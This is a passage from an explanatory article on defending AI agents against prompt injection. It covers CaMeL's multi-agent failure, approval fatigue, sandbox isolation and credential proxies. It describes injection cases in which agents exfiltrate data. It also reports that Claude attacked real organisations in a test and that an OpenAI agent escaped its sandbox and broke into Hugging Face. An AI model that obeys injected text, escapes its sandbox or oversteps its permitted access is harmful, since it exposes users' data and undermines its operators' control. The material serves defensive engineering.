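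None of AgentDojo's tools is designed to run code, and its attacks have goals such as sending money or messages. The results are good evidence that CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing tools, but they don't measure how often it would prevent remote code execution.

#### Where the separation breaks down

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third agent sent the message.

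The coordinator pasted the summary into an English instruction for the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, including a hidden line from the applicant database. It then wrote a plan that sent the data to Julie and to an outside email address. As in the hotel search, one program pasted data into text that another interpreted as instructions, but here the interpreter was a language model instead of `eval`.

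The proposed fix resembles a parameterised query. The coordinator sends its instruction separately from the untrusted values, which the third agent's privileged model never sees. No attack succeeded against this version. Its completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's, or 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

An attacker can also influence which part of an existing plan the agent follows. A plan for browsing the web might include a step for dismissing cookie notices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, and describes a successful attack in which an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Checking the page's code for the advertisement's label stopped the attack for one type of banner but failed for another.

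The tags can also miss information. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't tag a variable when the program skips a change to it. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, `rich` stays true and untagged, so a later step could reveal that the user is rich. Leaks like this expose secrets but don't run code. Garby and colleagues built a different agent system that tracks these cases, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound.

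### Why approving every action helps less over time

Many agents ask the user before running a command, and CaMeL can do the same when a policy doesn't allow a call. Approval works well when decisions are few and important. For example, someone about to send a payment has a good reason to check the recipient and usually knows who it should be.

User approval works less well when the agent asks constantly. At ten seconds each, 200 tool calls would take more than half an hour to approve, and ten seconds is rarely enough to understand an unfamiliar command. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so the user gets used to pressing "yes" without bad consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can probably make a harmful command look innocent. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell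 for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

Some users respond by turning the requests off. Rashidi cites a review of 290 reports of agents misusing files, which found that many frameworks offered a choice between unrestricted access and constant interruptions.

A program that asks for approval also has to wait for the answer before it runs untrusted code. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from a project before the user had said whether they trusted it (CVE-2025-59536), so a refusal could come too late.

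Developers can make approval prompts more useful by showing fewer of them. The program can allow routine calls with trusted values and ask only when something from an untrusted source would affect a payment, a command or a message to a stranger. It should then show the exact value and where it came from. A user who sees that Bob's new address came from a shared document is more likely to notice the attack than one who sees only "Send email?"

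The program can also postpone a decision until there is more evidence. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs whenever someone saves a set of changes. Many projects use hooks, so a person asked to approve the installation has little reason to refuse. Their system, Kairos, runs the agent in a virtual machine and lets it continue with a temporary copy of the hook. When the agent saves its changes, the hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. Kairos blocks the transfer, and the reviewer, a person or another language model, now has a clear reason to reject the hook.

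## Isolating code that has to run

Kairos could let a suspicious Git hook run because it controlled what left the virtual machine. Agents that analyse data or write software need this kind of protection all the time.

Controls inside the application, such as in-process filters, can't isolate code that has to run. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once the agent starts another program, the application can no longer see or control what that program does. The operating system still can, no matter how the program started.

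### Which kernel does the work

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles those calls.

A restricted process runs on the host's kernel under extra rules. On Linux, Landlock limits which files the process can access, and seccomp limits which system calls it can make. macOS has a similar feature called Seatbelt. OpenAI's Codex CLI works this way, according to *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown* (2026). A container also runs on the host's kernel, but gives the code its own files and its own view of the network and running programs.

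gVisor puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the host. As Docker explains, the Sentry intercepts every system call, handles what it can itself, and makes only heavily filtered requests to the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with a Linux kernel of its own, which the processor's virtualization features separate from the host.

WebAssembly is an instruction format that a runtime executes, often inside the application's own process. Code in this format can't make system calls and can use only the functions the application gives it. The runtime, rather than the operating system, enforces this boundary.

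| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Start-up and compatibility | If the host's kernel has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, and any files the rules allow | Milliseconds; runs most programs | Code may take over the host |
| Container | Kernel, and any mounted folders | Usually under a second; runs most Linux programs | Code may take over the host |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, through the Sentry | Slower system calls; some build tools fail | Usually out of reach |
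| MicroVM | Hardware, and the program that runs the virtual machine | Under a second to several seconds; needs virtualization support | Usually out of reach without a second flaw in the virtual machine software |
| WebAssembly | Usually the application's process | Starts quickly; needs specially compiled interpreters and libraries | Usually out of reach, but a flaw in the runtime exposes the application |

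*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products. While running a small data-analysis program, the three microVM products made between 8 and 25 kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 41, and the container product made 62. Each kind gives an attacker another part of the host's kernel to probe. The counts cover only the calls this program needed, though, and hostile code in a container could try many others.

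Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the flaws published in the two years to May 2026. The program that starts most containers, runc, had four, and all of them could help code escape. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Two of the microVM engines had two each, and three of those four might allow an escape. The third had none, but they don't count this in its favour because they found no public testing that would have revealed any. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 in the same period, and a container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program can trigger.

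How well a product isolates code depends on its settings and updates as well as its type. The container product, Daytona, ran its containers in a privileged mode that turned off Docker's usual restrictions on system calls. One microVM product, arrakis, still used an engine version it had adopted 471 days earlier. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested default settings on a single machine and didn't try to break out, so their figures measure exposure, not how often an attack would succeed.

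### A real kernel flaw

In July, Red Hat (2026) tested sandboxes against CVE-2026-31431, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. Its staff ran the same coding agent in a microVM, in a container guarded by NVIDIA's OpenShell, and with both together. OpenShell restricts files, system calls and network connections, but the code still uses the host's kernel.

| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
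|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent's environment variables to another machine | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use the kernel flaw to alter a file that another container reads | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |

OpenShell's protections were all active when the kernel attack succeeded. They rely on the kernel to enforce them, so they can't stop code that exploits the kernel. The microVM kept the code away from the host's kernel but, unlike OpenShell, had no rules about where the code could send data.

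Red Hat sells the microVM platform it tested, and it chose one attack to suit each protection. A microVM with its own network rules would also have stopped the leak. Red Hat describes the kernel attack as compromising the host, although the demonstration only changed a harmless marker file. Attackers had already exploited the flaw by May, when CISA added it to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

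### The cost of starting a sandbox

*Sandlock* (2026) describes a restricted-process sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, and argues that containers and microVMs are too cumbersome for Python code that runs for only 50 milliseconds. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that E2B, a hosted service, starts a microVM in under 200 milliseconds. An agent that used a new microVM for each of 50 tool calls would spend less than 10 seconds starting them, which is little compared with the time a model needs to generate 50 replies.

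Loading packages and data can take much longer. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes slow starts to the difficulty of preparing one small image that contains what most programs need. Its system keeps several small snapshots with different packages already loaded. This made start-up 3 to 22 times faster, but whole runs only 1.3 to 3.3 times faster. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes starting the sandbox an agent will probably need while the model is still writing.

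Compatibility can be harder to fix than speed. Willison asked Claude Code to test a microVM tool, but the agent was running in a virtual machine that didn't support another one inside it. Many Python libraries include compiled code that somebody has to rebuild for WebAssembly. Willison's own WebAssembly sandbox avoids some of this problem by using MicroPython, a smaller version of Python. GPT-5.5 had failed to break out of the sandbox by the time he released it, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that nobody can.

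Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, informally surveyed 68 people who used coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Most respondents came from his professional network, a startup community and his university, so the share among all users could be quite different. Sandboxes can also save users time. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and that adding a sandbox cut requests by 84%.

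### Four tools for coding agents

In November, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compared four current tools: nono, OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox. They take two approaches. According to Prasakis, nono uses Landlock or Seatbelt and shares the host's kernel, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox are microVMs. OpenShell combines Landlock and seccomp with a network policy that, according to NVIDIA, blocks every outgoing connection the operator hasn't allowed.

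A developer who mostly fears that a misled agent will delete files or leak keys could reasonably choose nono or OpenShell. Someone running programs from strangers has more reason to want a separate kernel. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that Docker Sandboxes also gives each microVM a private copy of Docker's container service. An agent can then build and test containers without controlling those on the host.

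There is little independent evidence for ranking such tools. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tried six attacks on nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two of TNG's own tools. None of the four blocked every attack, though TNG considered each better than no sandbox.

### Keeping keys outside

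A sandbox doesn't protect the credentials inside it from the code running there. Programs often inherit all the environment variables of the program that starts them, so an agent's code may receive a database password it doesn't need. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably through a service that issues short-lived ones.

Often the code doesn't need to see the key at all. Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison describes, uses a proxy, a program that relays network requests:

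1. The developer gives the real key to the proxy and names the site that may receive it.
2. The code in the sandbox gets a meaningless placeholder.
3. The code sends the placeholder with its request to the site.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the request is going to the named site.

If code sends the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker does not get the real secret. microsandbox offers a similar substitution, and *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes a host proxy that adds the agent's credentials.

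Hostile code can still use the key through the proxy. If the key grants permission to delete a database, the code can request the deletion without ever having access to the key itself. The key therefore needs narrow permissions, and a spending limit if it is for a paid service.

Many cloud servers can fetch temporary credentials from a special network address, even after the operator deletes the environment variables. The operator also has to block that address or give the machine an identity with no useful permissions.

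The service that controls the sandboxes also has to stay outside them, out of reach of the code they run. Code in a container with access to the host's Docker service can start another container with the host's whole disk mounted. Access to an agent framework's own server can be just as dangerous, because sandboxed code that can reach an endpoint like Langflow's code checker can use it to run a second program outside the sandbox. The code also must not be able to reach the page where an operator changes the network rules, or it could give itself permission to contact a new site.

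### Limiting the network and files

The safest setting is no network access, which suits an agent that only analyses an uploaded file. If the code needs to download packages, the operator can allow particular sites through a proxy. NVIDIA also advises restricting DNS lookups, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the domain names that a program looks up.

Attackers can steal data even through an approved site. *How We Contain Claude* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's account of its sandboxes, describes an attack in which a malicious file contained the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude used the key to upload files to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the request because it went to Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept only the session credential issued to the virtual machine.

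A shared service can also connect sandboxes that are supposed to be separate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, describes agents in different sandboxes changing one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache.

Operators need to test whether the limits work. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection on. A review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations, thinking they were part of the exercise. Even a correctly configured limit may not contain a very capable model. Prasakis describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox in 2026 by exploiting several flaws in turn, then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

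File access needs similar limits. An agent working on one project needs access to that project's folder, not the developer's whole home directory. Source documents can be read-only, with a separate folder for results. *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown* reports that Codex CLI's Linux sandbox limits where code can write but lets it read files much more widely. The sandbox turns network access off by default, so a user who turns it on should first check what the code can read.

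NVIDIA also recommends blocking the agent from changing its own configuration, even inside the project folder, because some settings name programs that run outside the sandbox. It recommends asking the user for approval each time an action breaks the normal rules. If a user allows one harmless change to a start-up file and the program saves the approval, an attacker can use it later.

A sandbox that lasts for months collects old keys, source code and downloaded programs. Deleting the sandbox after each task removes them. If that is too slow, NVIDIA suggests rebuilding it on a schedule, such as once a week.

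### Prime Radiant's external sandboxes

Developers also have to decide whether to run the agent itself inside the sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that Willison built with the research lab Prime Radiant, all of which keep the agent outside. The agent, which can be Claude Code, Codex or Pi, runs on the user's Mac as usual but sends its commands to a separate Linux system.

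One prototype emulates a PC in WebAssembly, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses a virtual machine through Microsoft's Quicksand. All three accept commands the same way, so a user can switch sandboxes without replacing the agent. The code can affect the outside world only through folders the user mounts and a proxy that allows chosen sites. The network is off by default, and the proxy can add keys to requests without revealing them.

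Willison chose this arrangement because it prevents the agent from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings, and because a clear boundary is easier to check. The sandbox doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so it also protects people who use cheaper models, which he considers easier to mislead.

However, the sandbox doesn't protect the user's computer from flaws in the agent's own software. OpenCode's sign-in flaw, for example, would still have let an attacker's command run there. The sandbox also doesn't isolate a local MCP server that the agent starts itself. The user also has to disable the agent's ordinary tools for commands and files, as Willison's example for Pi does, or the model could use those instead. Running the whole agent in a microVM would protect the computer from these flaws, but the agent's settings would then be inside the microVM too, as would its login unless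 a proxy supplied it.

The WebAssembly prototype is the easiest to try because it needs only Node.js, a common JavaScript runtime. It emulates a 32-bit processor, so it can't run programs built only for 64-bit machines. An earlier tool that Willison built on the same emulator typically took 10 to 30 seconds to start in a browser. Willison presents these prototypes as a way to explore the idea.

### What the host does with the results

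Isolation also depends on what the host does with the sandbox's output. Semantic Kernel's download helper (CVE-2026-25592) copied a script out of a sound sandbox into a folder where Windows would run it. A coding agent can cause the same problem without a faulty helper, because its job is to change files the developer will use.

If an agent edits a project's tests inside a microVM and the developer then runs them on a laptop, the agent's code runs outside the microVM with the developer's permissions. The developer could run the tests in the microVM too, and read the changes before using them anywhere else. Git hooks and build scripts need particular care because they run during routine work.

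Messages from isolated code need the same caution as files. Willison reports a flaw that Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT, which displays interactive web pages in an isolated frame. A page in the frame could send a message to the main ChatGPT page, which inserted part of it as HTML. After several more steps, the attacker's script ran in the main page with access to the user's account. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

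### One command in three places

Suppose a company's agent answers questions about spreadsheets by writing Python. An attacker sends a spreadsheet with an instruction hidden in one cell. When an employee asks for a summary, the model follows the instruction and adds code to its program to send the attacker every file and key it can find.

In the first case, the program runs in the server's own process. In the second, it runs in a container that has a copy of the server's keys and normal network access, but no folders from the host. In the third, it runs in a microVM that contains only the spreadsheet, has no network access, and is destroyed after the task.

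| What the attacker wants | Server process | Container with the server's keys | Disposable microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's keys | Gets them | Gets them | Gets nothing |
| Other customers' files | Gets any that the server can read | Finds none in the container, but may fetch them with the keys | Gets nothing |
| Access to the internal network | Can reach whatever the server can | Can reach whatever the container's network allows | Has none |
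| Control of the server | Can alter any program or file that the server's account can change | Needs an escape, or a key that gives control | Needs an escape |
| A way back in later | Can install one | Can keep using the stolen keys | Has none unless the host runs something from the output |
| A false summary | Can produce one | Can produce one | Can produce one |

OSV's entry for PraisonAI's `print` escape lists most of the attacker's gains in the server column. The container looks much safer, but if it holds a key to the customer database, the attacker can use that key to copy the records from their own computer. Deleting the container afterwards doesn't revoke its keys, so the company still has to replace every one.

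In the microVM, the command runs but finds no keys and can't contact the attacker. It can still change the totals in the summary, or print another instruction that goes back to the model as the tool's result. If the agent can also send email, that instruction could be to email the spreadsheet to the attacker. The server should therefore treat the program's output as untrusted, just like the spreadsheet.
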